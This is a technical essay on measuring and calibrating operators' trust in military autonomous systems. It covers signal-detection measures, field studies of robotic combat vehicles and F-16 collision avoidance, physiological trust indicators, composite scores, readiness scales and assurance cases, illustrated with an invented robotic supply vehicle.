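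Whether he is now too cautious depends on how harmful each type of mistake is. Before the accident, he relied on 4 wrong outputs and rejected 4 right ones. Now he relies on 1 wrong output and rejects 21 right ones. Count the harm of rejecting a right output as 1 unit. If relying on a wrong output is ten times as harmful, the total harm from his mistakes falls from 44 units to 31. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it rises from 8 to 22. A tester therefore needs to know how harmful each type of mistake is, as well as how often it happens, before calling an operator's trust too low.

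These measures are imprecise when the system makes few errors. If an operator relies on 4 of 20 wrong outputs, their true rate of relying on wrong outputs could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 44%. If the supply vehicle proposes 60 route changes a month and 95% are right, the team will wait nearly seven months for 20 wrong ones. The team can plant errors in a simulator to save time, but operators who see many errors will start to trust the system less, so the test will measure their reliance on a less accurate system than the real one.

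The team also has to decide which outputs were right. Engineers should judge each one without knowing what the operator did or how the run ended, since a detour that led to a breakdown may have been sensible when the vehicle proposed it.

Extreme rates also cause a problem, because z is infinite at 0% or 100%. For an operator who accepts everything, H and F are both 100%. A common correction adds half an acceptance and half a rejection to each group. For the operator mentioned earlier who accepted all 48 sound route changes and all 12 bad ones, this gives a d′ of 0.55 even though he did not distinguish between them, because the groups differ in size. Testers should report the two conditional rates next to d′ so that readers can see such cases.

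### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

Field tests rarely supply such clean data. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a platoon that tried out armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight soldiers trained as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles, which they controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles. Another four operated the armoured vehicles. All twelve practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the exercises.

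Evaluators scored the four robotic-vehicle crews' shooting in seven engagements each, with 70 points out of 100 needed to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Three crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points. The fourth crew, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and destroy its targets.

Their stated trust was low to moderate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robotic vehicles' operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings at 26 on average, while the gunners rated theirs at 51. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness at 1.6 and gunners at 3.5, both below the neutral 4. The gap between operators and gunners is only suggestive, because there were so few soldiers and their answers varied so widely.

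The soldiers' behaviour fitted their answers. They did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to its users. In reviews after the exercises, soldiers said they worried about safety and reliability, and the systems didn't always make clear what had gone wrong. There were also technical faults, and safety limits restricted the vehicles' speed in autonomous mode.

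That speed limit is a rival explanation, because a crew that has to find and hit targets quickly has a reason to drive by hand even if it fully trusts the autonomous mode to arrive safely. The gunnery scores don't resolve this either, since crews earned them while doing much of the work themselves. The study also gives no failure rate for the autonomous driving, so the soldiers may have trusted a decent machine too little or correctly judged an unfinished one.

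One result suggests that trust spreads within a crew. Gunners gave the vehicle's autonomous driving a poor rating although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced them. If so, a tester who treats the gunners' and operators' answers as independent partly counts the same opinion twice.

The researchers also analysed what crews said to each other during four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6–8% of the language in a typical run, compared with 2.7% in ordinary text and speech. In the lowest-scoring run, the share was about 4%. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words could indicate how well a team functions, and perhaps its trust. But a crew that spots fewer targets also has fewer to talk about, so the low share may be a result of poor shooting rather than a clue to its cause.

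### Pilots and automatic collision avoidance

The US Air Force has tracked trust in one fielded system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), for several years. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who leave it on.

A collision avoidance system that pulls up too early gets in the pilot's way. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the developers of one such system used pilots' behaviour to find an acceptable moment for it to pull up. Pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant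 to. From these flights, the developers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the point when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. Time suited the problem better than height above the ground, which earlier efforts had used.

A similar test could explain some of the supply vehicle's interventions. Suppose operators take over when the vehicle is 8 seconds from the edge of the cleared lane, but its safety monitor does not act until 3 seconds. Many takeovers would then happen before the monitor would have acted. Even if the vehicle could stop in time, operators would keep intervening until it braked early enough for them to feel comfortable.

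In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to trust. Pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests, a pull-up like the one they had learned in training, and two arrows on the display that moved together as a recovery approached. These are the pilots' own explanations for their trust, so they can't show how much each feature contributed to it.

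Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, an Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, summarizes a larger study of operational F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, describe the first year's interviews, which covered how pilots formed their opinions, the stories they heard and the effect on their flying. Trust rose each year:

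| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. A tester who counted how often the system was on would partly have measured unit policy. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues treat culture and organization as influences on test pilots' trust in the same system, which is another reason to record the rules a pilot flies under.

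Stories then changed many pilots' minds. Lyons describes a video of the system saving a student pilot as a tipping point. Pilots also gained direct experience as activations became more common and as they practised a related function that performs the recovery on request. Meanwhile, the researchers worked with engineers to improve the system, and by the third year a fix for unwanted activations was forthcoming.

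The rise in trust was therefore at least partly deserved, but the study doesn't show that trust ended at the right level. A rescue is good evidence that the system can work but weak evidence of how often it does, and pilots it fails to save may not survive to report the failure. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, so part of the rise could reflect who took part.

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who over-trust the system may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. A questionnaire score of "very high" can't show whether this is happening, but analysts could use flight-recorder data to compare how close pilots came to the ground before and after their squadron received the system. If the margin shrank on similar missions, pilots might be offsetting some of the system's safety benefit by taking more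 risks.

### Gaze, heart rate and AI pilots

A pilot in a dogfight can't stop to fill in a questionnaire, so physiological measures are attractive. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme aims to increase pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2024), an AI agent flew a modified fighter called the X-62A with a safety pilot in the cockpit. Officials called the results impressive but withheld details such as how often the AI won, citing national security, so outsiders can't compare the pilots' trust with how well the AI fought.

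Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes the programme's first phase, in which a team led by the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust by combining physiological data with data on how they interacted with the system. The next step was to compare trust with what the AI could do. *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article, reports that test pilots at the University of Iowa flew in a jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. The AI generated commands, but a safety pilot carried them out. Researchers considered where a pilot's head pointed. They also borrowed a measure from self-driving cars called miles per disengagement, which is the distance covered between occasions when a person takes over.

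How much an operator watches a system may indicate trust, but it also depends on what else he has to do. *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, an Army study described below, cites earlier work in which people who trusted a system looked at it less. Suppose the supply vehicle's operator has little else to do, and watches its video 50% of the time when the vehicle is unreliable and 30% when it is reliable. With a second task, the figures are 20% and 15%. A fall from 50% to 20% would then reflect his workload, but could be mistaken for a large gain in trust. Testers need to measure all four conditions to separate the effects of trust and workload.

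Workload also changes within a dogfight. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, studied how it varies between phases of combat while an autonomous pilot flies, considering factors such as the distance between the aircraft and the tasks in the cockpit. A pilot's pulse may rise as an opponent closes in even if the pilot fully trusts the AI, so researchers measuring trust have to compare similar moments.

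Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres in which the autonomy's control of the aircraft was simulated. Pilots worked on other combat tasks, with and without a system that helped them divide their attention. With the system, their task performance and trust increased and their workload fell. This suggests that trust depends on this system as well as on the autonomy. But the three changes came together, so pilots may have trusted the aircraft more because their job had become easier. The increase in trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the aircraft too little before.

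The Army study, *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023), shows how hard it is to infer trust from physiological measurements. The researchers analysed data from seven soldiers who crewed a simulated armoured vehicle and two robotic ones. Over two weeks and 17 scenarios, the soldiers wore heart, breathing and brain sensors and eye-tracking glasses, and rated their trust in questionnaires. The researchers examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables.

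One measure was heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which tends to fall under stress. It was higher when soldiers trusted their teammates more (a correlation of 0.22) but lower when they trusted the technology more (−0.30). A fall in variability could therefore reflect more trust in the technology, less trust in teammates or just a stressful mission. The correlations were also weak. Even heart rate, which had one of the stronger correlations with trust in the technology (0.37), accounted for only about 14% of the variation in that trust.

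Testing so many variables also produces false leads. Crowell and colleagues compared 287 physiological measures with each of the 12 items in Jian's trust survey, making 3,444 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 170 apparent links. They applied a much stricter threshold in this part of the analysis and found links for only 4 of the 12 items. They found none for trust in teammates, which casts some doubt on the earlier result for heart-rate variability. All the data also came from the same seven people, a problem that a stricter threshold doesn't solve.

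The surviving links may reflect something other than trust. Soldiers who trusted the technology showed more variation in pupil size, but Crowell and colleagues point out that other research ties such changes to boredom and fatigue. The technology reduced the soldiers' workload, so the sensor may have detected that they had less to do. In another part of the analysis, a model separated wary soldiers from the rest perfectly, but the researchers attribute this to unbalanced data and probable overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of a particular sample. They call the work exploratory and plan studies that vary how much people trust the system.

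For now, a test team can use such signals to decide which moments to examine more closely, but it has much less reason to include a measure like pulse in a trust score. If an operator's gaze suddenly fixes on the vehicle's video, the team can replay that moment and ask him what he saw.

### Delegating triage to an AI

Conditional reliance rates cannot be calculated for decisions where nobody can say which output was right. British and American researchers studied one such case in October 2025, in trials at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, describes the trials. They used methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme, which investigates whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities.

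The researchers chose triage problems with no correct answer. A medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and his victim, or between two soldiers with comparable injuries, one of them from a background like the medic's own. Other choices concerned how long patients might live and with what quality of life. The trial worked as follows:

1. Participants made decisions in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, which gave the researchers a profile of each person's priorities.
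2. An AI imitated the reasoning of a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't.
3. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them.
4. Only after the exercise did they learn that the medic was an AI.

Willingness to delegate is close to trust itself, since it measures what a person would hand over before circumstances force the choice. Comparing matched and mismatched medics also isolates the effect of shared priorities better than a survey of attitudes to AI could. Participants did not know they were judging an AI, so they could not react to the idea of a machine. But they may have taken it for a human colleague, and they might be less willing to delegate once they know the truth. Telling half the participants in advance would show how much this matters.

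Dstl reports no results from the trials, only that the analysis will inform its research on how people and AI work together. Even if the trials clearly showed that medics prefer an AI with their own priorities, that would not show that the AI is a good medic. A medic might trust an AI precisely because it copied his preference for his own side. A tester would have to check the AI's decisions separately against medical and legal rules.

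### Measuring the team

Wojton and colleagues argue that testers can't predict a team's performance from its members' individual results. Suppose the supply vehicle detects 90% of flooded fords and its operator also detects 90%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of them. But if they use the same camera and miss the same fords, they still miss 10%. Testing the vehicle and the operator separately would give the same results in both cases.

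Wojton and colleagues call a person and a machine a team only if they pursue the same goal, both affect the situation and coordinate their actions. By this standard, the supply vehicle and its operator are a team when they settle on a route together, while a truck that simply obeys its steering wheel is a tool. For teams, the briefing groups measures under three headings:

| Heading | What it covers | Example for the supply vehicle |
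|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team brings to the test | Whether the operator knows who controls the vehicle when the link fails |
| Interaction | How the members work together | Whether the operator and the vehicle agree on which fords are passable |
| Performance | What the team achieves | Time from the request to the delivery |

The first row concerns role clarity, which the team can test by cutting the link without warning and asking the operator who is in control. If he is wrong in 6 of 40 cases, then in those cases he may send a stop command to a vehicle that can't receive it. The team wouldn't see this confusion in arrival rates or acceptance rates until somebody stepped in front of the vehicle.

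Interventions are also easier to interpret as part of teamwork. Wojton and colleagues cite research in which a moderate number of interventions improved performance and too many made it worse. Suppose 75% of runs succeed when operators never intervene, 90% when they intervene twice and 70% when they intervene eight times. Rewarding fewer interventions would help the operators who intervene eight times but could hurt those who intervene twice. Difficult runs both prompt more interventions and fail more often, so testers should compare runs over similar ground.

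Section 5.4.3 of the Department of Defense guidebook likewise recommends measuring role clarity, awareness of the situation, and communication. It adds that the test should depend on how closely a person is involved, and a single run of the supply vehicle can include all three levels it describes:

- When the vehicle waits for the operator to approve a detour, he is "in the loop". Testers should check whether the screen gives him what he needs to decide.
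- When it drives by itself while he watches, he is "on the loop". Testers should measure whether it detects problems and alerts him, and whether he responds effectively.
- When the link is down, he is "out of the loop". Testers should check whether the vehicle works reliably and stays within his instructions.

One reliance figure for the whole run would mix these situations, so testers should report each separately.

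The guidebook suggests measures of accuracy, response time and how well the team fulfils the commander's intent. It also recommends tests that allow for stress, workload and fatigue. For the supply vehicle, testers could repeat the same set of good and bad detours at the start and end of a night shift. If an operator accepts 20% of the bad detours at 10 p.m. and 60% at 4 a.m., the cause may be fatigue rather than greater trust in the vehicle.

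According to the guidebook, validating the measures takes specialist staff and significant investment, and the methods assume that people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress. The guidebook also describes the department's own models and measures of human–machine teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature". A program with little money could start by marking in its existing log which outputs were right, which decisions followed orders and when the link was down.

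## Turning measurements into design and acceptance decisions

Once a team has logged which outputs were right and which ones operators relied on, it can decide what to change. A low trust score alone isn't enough to decide this, because the remedy depends on whether the machine deserves more trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) plots trust against readiness for this reason. All figures for the supply vehicle are again invented.

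### Matching the remedy to the fault

| | Operators trust it | Operators distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| It works well in these conditions | Use it and keep measuring | Improve the interface or the training |
| It works badly in these conditions | Limit its use, warn operators or withdraw it | Repair it before trying to change anyone's mind |

A team should fill in this table separately for each set of conditions. For example, the supply vehicle may need better training for dry tracks by day and a ban on use on muddy tracks at night.

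The top row also requires evidence about the machine itself. The distrustful robotic vehicle crews that Brewer and colleagues studied at Fort Carson seem to belong in the top right cell, but they earned their gunnery scores partly by working manually. If the autonomous functions were as poor as the crews thought, more training would be the wrong remedy.

If a system does work well, the pattern of rejections can show why operators distrust it. Suppose the vehicle's operators reject 30% of its sound route changes on dry tracks:

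- If they also reject about 30% of the bad ones, they can't tell good from bad. The screen should show them what separates the two, such as the depth of the water at a ford.
- If they reject 95% of the bad ones, they can tell them apart but are too cautious for the stakes. They need practice in which they see how the detours they rejected would have turned out.
- If they accept sound changes on routes they know and reject them elsewhere, they may lack a map or local knowledge, and training on the vehicle won't supply either.

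Good performance alone may not persuade people. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people decided whether a signal was present with help from an automated aid that also reported its level of certainty. The aid's sensitivity, d′, was 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if it made misses and false alarms equally often. People still used it poorly, combining its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

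To address under-trust, Razin and Alexander recommend telling trainees the system's limits, starting with small or low-risk tasks, and handing over functions one at a time. This gradual handover may also limit contagion, since a fault in route planning is less likely to damage trust in braking if operators have already seen the brakes work. Simulation lets operators experience failures without anyone getting hurt.

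Hobbs and colleagues describe how NASA took similar steps with AEGIS, software that chooses what a Mars rover should photograph or analyse. NASA first uploaded it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years and the team could accept more risk. At first the software planned some steps of an observation without carrying them out, so that people could check its choices. It went into routine use on the Curiosity rover in 2016 and later became part of the Perseverance rover's primary mission.

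The brigade could copy this by having the vehicle's software propose routes while a person drives. Operators would see its choices at little risk, but not the results of the choices the driver didn't follow. If the software proposes the north ford and the driver takes the south one, nobody learns whether the vehicle would have got across the north one.

### Restricting a system that people trust too much

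Over-trust needs a different response because more familiarity can make it worse. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down the two friendly aircraft mentioned earlier, killing three people. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning it.

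The system's record gave little support for that trust, because nine interceptions out of nine showed that it could hit missiles but did not test whether it would spare friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander report that testing before the war included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included. Razin and Alexander suggest that better training, doctrine and interface design might have helped.

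A warning is the easiest remedy to add, but it works only if the operator notices it, believes it and has time to act. A limit doesn't depend on the operator's attention. For example, the vehicle's software could block night runs after heavy rain unless the company commander unlocks them.

A limit can also be worth more than a complete ban. Under the earlier scoring, a run with arrival probability p is worth 14p − 4 points and a crewed truck is worth 7. Suppose the platoon needs 20 deliveries on dry tracks by day, where p is 95%, and 10 on muddy nights, where p is 55%:

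| Policy | Value of the month's deliveries |
|---|---|
| Vehicle for all 30 | 20 × 9.3 + 10 × 3.7 = 223 |
| Crewed truck for all 30 | 30 × 7 = 210 |
| Vehicle on dry days, truck on muddy nights | 20 × 9.3 + 10 × 7 = 256 |

Withdrawing the vehicle makes sense when nobody can predict which runs will be dangerous, or when it is worse than the truck everywhere. But withdrawal is hard to order. Razin and Alexander note that leaders often feel pressure to make a program succeed and put more money into it after repeated failures. A commander can reduce this pressure by writing down, before the first run, which results would end the trial.

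Tate argues that changes to training or the interface after delivery can't generally solve problems built into the way people and machines share the work. He gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. No amount of training will make that car trustworthy, because people are bad at watching a task they have no part in. Measurements of how operators use a prototype are therefore most valuable while the designers can still change how the work is divided.

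### Why more transparency can make calibration worse

Designers often respond to distrust by having the machine explain its behavior. This sometimes works, but Razin and Alexander call it a widespread myth that explanations automatically increase trust. A good explanation of a poor machine should lower trust. That makes trust better calibrated, although a program office that promised more trust may not consider it a success.

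Explanations can also mislead. Reading them takes time, and a busy operator may become confused or stop checking. A simplified account of the machine's reasoning can leave out the factor that matters, causing too much trust in some cases and too little in others. Razin and Alexander also cite research that found users seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether to trust the machine. An explanation can then reassure them even if it contains no useful information.

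A tester can check for this by measuring how operators treat sound and bad outputs under each display. Suppose the brigade tries three screens:

| Screen | Sound changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed route only | 85% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Route and a paragraph of reasons | 95% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Route and the measured depth of each ford | 90% | 15% | 2.3 |

The paragraph of reasons raises acceptance most, and a survey might well record higher trust. But with it, operators also accept many more bad changes and are slightly worse at telling good changes from bad ones. The depth reading helps because it lets operators predict a failure. This fits with Razin and Alexander, who report strong evidence that people who can predict a system's behavior have better calibrated trust in its capability.

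Tate also objects to the metaphor of transparency because it suggests that everyone would see the same truth through a clear enough window. An engineer may need the software's internal records to find a fault, while an operator with 30 seconds to judge a detour needs the water level. Tate considers an explanation useful if it improves people's reliance or gives someone better grounds for confidence in a specific claim.

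Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, argues in *Trust but Verify*, a paper on language models as aids to military planning, that commanders shouldn't expect a justification for a model's output during a fight. He reasons that stopping for an explanation takes time and that officers' own explanations are often rationalizations. He wants detailed records for review afterwards. His point about timing is persuasive, but the comparison with officers is weaker, because commanders have years of experience with how tired or frightened people go wrong and none with a new model.

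### Is there a minimum performance for trust?

A program office might also want a number above which it can expect trust. Razin and Alexander cite a threshold of 70% to 85% for forming trust, depending on the task. That range comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, so it rests on research about the automation of more than twenty years ago.

The percentage also depends on whether the tester counts subtasks or runs. In the earlier example of a run with five subtasks, the vehicle's 95% per subtask is well above the range, but its 77% per run is in the middle of it. Operators' trust can't depend on which figure the tester reports.

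People also respond to the kind of failure, not just the rate. Hobbs and colleagues cite a study in which a pilot said that one mistake by an automatic system would probably lead pilots to switch it off, so a system that fails only once in a hundred flights could still lose its users. Yet research on imperfect detection aids has found that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Dependence isn't the same as trust, so this doesn't disprove the threshold, but testers can't count on poor performance to prevent over-reliance.

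The range also doesn't show whether a system is good enough. The sergeant with no other way to get ammunition should send the vehicle if it has more than a 29% chance of arriving, while a commander who could send a crewed truck instead should require 79%. For a machine that decides whether a person is a legitimate target, being right 85% of the time would be far too low a standard.

The figure still has a modest use in planning. If the vehicle arrives on 60% of its runs, the brigade should probably spend money on the vehicle before paying for a course to build operators' trust. For acceptance, the commander should use a standard derived from the decision and its alternatives.

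### What happens when metrics become one score

Acceptance decisions usually involve several measurements, and a composite score combines them into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which the tester multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results.

Suppose two invented systems are competing for a contract. System X scores 90 out of 100 on reliability and 60 on predictability, and system Y scores 75 and 80. With a weight of 0.6 on reliability and 0.4 on predictability, X wins:

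X = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78
Y = 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 80 = 77

With equal weights, Y wins by 77.5 to 75. The ranking reverses when the weight on reliability exceeds 0.57, so a committee that chooses 0.6 because it is a round number changes which system wins.

The scales matter as much as the weights. The committee might decide that reliability below 70 is worthless and rescale the range from 70 to 100 to run from 0 to 100. X's reliability score then becomes 67 and Y's becomes 17. With equal weights, X now scores higher overall, 63 to 48. Both scales are defensible, but with equal weights, the same difference in reliability affects the total more on the new scale.

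A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a system that scored 100 on reliability and 45 on predictability would tie with X at 78. This may be acceptable when trading speed against fuel use, but extra speed doesn't make up for hitting people.

Two alternatives avoid this. A tester can set a minimum for each metric and reject any system that falls short on one, or can report a profile, which lists the metrics separately:

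| Method | X | Y | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | 78 | 77 | A strength can hide a weakness, and the result depends on the weights and scales |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 75 | 77.5 | The same |
| Minimum of 70 on both | Fails | Passes | A score of 69 counts the same as a score of 10 |
| Minimum of 80 on reliability and 50 on predictability | Passes | Fails | The same |
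| Profile | 90 and 60 | 75 and 80 | Someone still has to choose |

Setting minimum scores also takes judgement, but each minimum is a claim that people can challenge. An engineer can explain why a vehicle that scores below 70 for predictability is unsafe near soldiers, but would find it much harder to explain why predictability deserves a weight of 0.4.

A team can combine the methods by setting minimums for anything that could kill people or lose the mission, then giving the commander a profile of the systems that pass. If there are too many to compare by eye, the team can use a weighted sum to help sort them, provided that it also tries other reasonable weights and reports whether the order changes. The order of X and Y does change with the weights, so the choice between them depends on what the buyer values.

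### A trust score for bomb-disposal robots

Composite scores are attractive because gaining first-hand experience is expensive and can be dangerous. In *Technology Trust*, a research proposal from the Naval Postgraduate School, Anderson and Mun (2019) suggested using a score as a substitute for that experience. They had interviewed a small group of serving and former military personnel who used equipment that could injure them if it failed. The interviewees considered hands-on experience critical, gave a team's opinion of a device as much weight as their own, and preferred simple, older equipment.

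The proposed HAL score has three parts: hardware, algorithms and links. Anderson and Mun compare hardware to the body, algorithms to thoughts and links to the senses. Each part gets 0 to 100 points based on several attributes, for a maximum total of 300. In a later version of the paper, Anderson and Mun (2021) explain that they copied this format from the Marine Corps fitness test, which scores pull-ups, crunches and a three-mile run the same way. They left the search for better weights to future research.

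Equal weights allow the compensation described above. A robot that scores 100, 100 and 40 has the same total, 240, as one that scores 80 on each part. If the first robot's 40 is its score for links, it might stop responding beside a bomb.

Anderson and Mun also liken HAL to a credit score, which predicts risk from a person's record. Lenders can check credit scores against whether earlier borrowers repaid, but a new robot has few past missions to check a HAL score against. Until someone compares HAL scores with failures in the field, the points are expert opinion expressed as numbers. The 2021 paper acknowledges that an inaccurate score would have a significant effect but leaves that effect out of scope. This is a serious gap because the score is meant for people who don't yet have the experience to notice when it is wrong.

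In their 2019 slides, Anderson and Mun planned three experiments around Marine bomb-disposal technicians:

1. A questionnaire would test whether presenting a system under the three HAL headings affected trust. They had already given it to one Marine unit.
2. After a field trial, a second questionnaire would record what users had learned from experience, which would help to establish the score.
3. A controlled experiment would show people hypothetical HAL scores and test whether these affected their willingness to adopt a system.

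Anderson and Mun later presented results from an experiment in which 62 participants considered a new bomb-disposal mission on and near the coast. Each participant learned about three real systems: one under direct control, one under remote control and one autonomous. One group received the vendor's information, a second received information arranged under the HAL headings, and a third received operational information. Participants then rated each system's usefulness, ease of use and risk, and said whether they intended to use it.

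Operational information increased acceptance compared with both the vendor's information (p = 0.045) and the HAL presentation (p = 0.070). It also reduced the perceived risk of hardware failure, but not of failures in the algorithms or links. The HAL headings helped little, raising two of the four usefulness ratings for the remote-controlled system. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on average.

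This experiment tested HAL as a way of arranging information, not the 300-point score, so it can't show whether such a score would change anyone's trust. The evidence for operational information is also fairly weak, because participants judged systems from descriptions and Anderson and Mun used a 10% significance level, under which chance alone produces a positive result in one comparison out of ten. Anderson (2021), in his dissertation of the same name, concludes that people can't develop trust in a technology in high-risk scenarios without operational information. The experiment supports the more modest claim that such information helped these participants accept three systems, but it doesn't show that they were right to accept them.

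### Two scales for spacecraft

Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, keep trust and readiness apart. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, developed by a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs American spy satellites), have a separate nine-level scale for each.

The readiness scale covers how well tests support the software, how realistic its setting is, how complete the code is and how well it works with operators. A level 1 system is an idea with no code, while a level 9 system has succeeded in real operations for more than one program.

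The trust scale records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and where:

| Trust level | Who accepts the system |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, first in basic tests and then in varied conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment and then in real operations |
| 8 | An operator, in varied conditions that include known causes of error |
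| 9 | The whole community of operators |

The paper applies both scales to a hypothetical spacecraft that learns to dock with another. At readiness level 7, the real spacecraft practises in orbit with a partner simulated on a ground computer, so it can't hit anything. At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in stages, and at each stage the software plans its next action and asks permission before taking it.

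Reporting readiness and trust separately preserves information that an average would lose. For example, a system with readiness 9 and trust 3 and a system with readiness 3 and trust 9 both average 6. The first has been proven in operations, but its operators still have little trust in it, so they need demonstrations and training. The second is an early prototype that every operator accepts, so someone needs to stop people from using it.

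The trust scale is a flawed guide to calibration because it treats more acceptance as progress. If operators correctly reject the docking software when the sun blinds its camera, their rejection keeps the system below level 9. A program manager under pressure to reach the top level might try to change the operators' minds instead of fixing the camera. The definitions also need editing. At readiness level 7, the criterion for code is early prototypes, the same as at level 3, even though level 6 already requires software that meets all flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues call the scales a starting point for discussion, which is a better use for them than writing them into a contract.

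### A weighted ranking of language models

Perry's paper shows how hard it can be to apply weights to real data. He judges language models on character, competence and control, the qualities he thinks officers judge in a lieutenant. He weights each metric under these headings from 0.8 to 1.5. Knowledge of facts and resistance to false premises get 1.5, resistance to inventing facts gets 1.4, and privacy gets 0.8 because military networks are already secure.

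Perry used these weights to decide which results to emphasize, and then compared the models by judgement. He didn't multiply any scores by the weights. The metrics used different scales, and he had no standard way to convert them. He says so, but a reader who saw only his table, titled "Weighted assessment", could easily think he had calculated weighted scores.

The calculation might have given privacy more influence than he intended. His table has six rows for privacy, the quality he values least, and one for each of the two metrics he weights most heavily. If someone converted the results to a common scale and added up the weighted rows, privacy would outweigh those two metrics combined, by 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 to 3.0, because the benchmark happened to measure it in more ways.

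Perry's weights are also inconsistent with his stated requirements. He calls invented facts and brittleness under stress unacceptable, but in a weighted sum a model can make up for both by being polite. A minimum standard would fit his argument better. His results also suggest the need for one, since one model came second on factual knowledge but did poorly on nearly everything else.

Perry concludes that models from OpenAI and Meta were the strongest candidates. That ranking is now mainly of historical interest because it uses 2024 benchmark data on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which much newer models have replaced. It also leaves out control. Perry proposes scores for transparency and for tracing outputs to their sources, each with a weight of 1.3, but the benchmark measured neither. These may be the most important measurements for a commander who has to answer for the result.

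### The assurance case

Unlike a score, an assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the decision. Tate defines an assurance case as a collection of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Safety and cybersecurity engineers use assurance cases routinely, and international standards bodies have adopted the method.

The case starts with a claim about a specific use and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. It needs at least one argument for each part of Tate's definition of trustworthiness: doing the job, avoiding harm and being used correctly. This turns a request for "trust" into a list of claims, each with a named audience and a required level of confidence. Testing supplies the evidence, so the team can also use the list to identify the tests it needs.

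The case for the supply vehicle might begin with this claim: for the next month, the vehicle is fit to carry up to 300 kilograms to the forward position at night on dry ground, with its current software and under the supervision of the six trained operators. The supporting arguments could be:

| Argument | Evidence | Weak point | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delivers | It arrived on all 26 dry night runs, which supports about 92% reliability at 90% confidence. The commander requires 80%. | All the runs faced the same jammer | Suspend night runs if the enemy changes its jamming |
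| It avoids harm | It stayed inside the cleared lane in 60 staged approaches to the edge, and stopped for a dummy casualty 45 times out of 45 | 45 clean stops support only 95% reliability, which is too low where people walk | Keep everyone out of the lane until the vehicle has stopped |
| Operators use it correctly | In a simulator, they rejected 41 of 48 bad route changes and accepted 90% of the sound ones | A simulator is calmer than a night under enemy drones | Have engineers review every route change each week |

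The claim excludes mud because the vehicle failed on three of its six muddy runs, and snow because nobody has tested it there. The claim also expires, and it ends early if the software is updated or the vehicle fails at least twice in any block of ten runs. The two-failure rule would suspend the claim by mistake in about 9% of blocks if the vehicle's true arrival rate is still 95%, and would catch a fall to 70% in about 85% of blocks.

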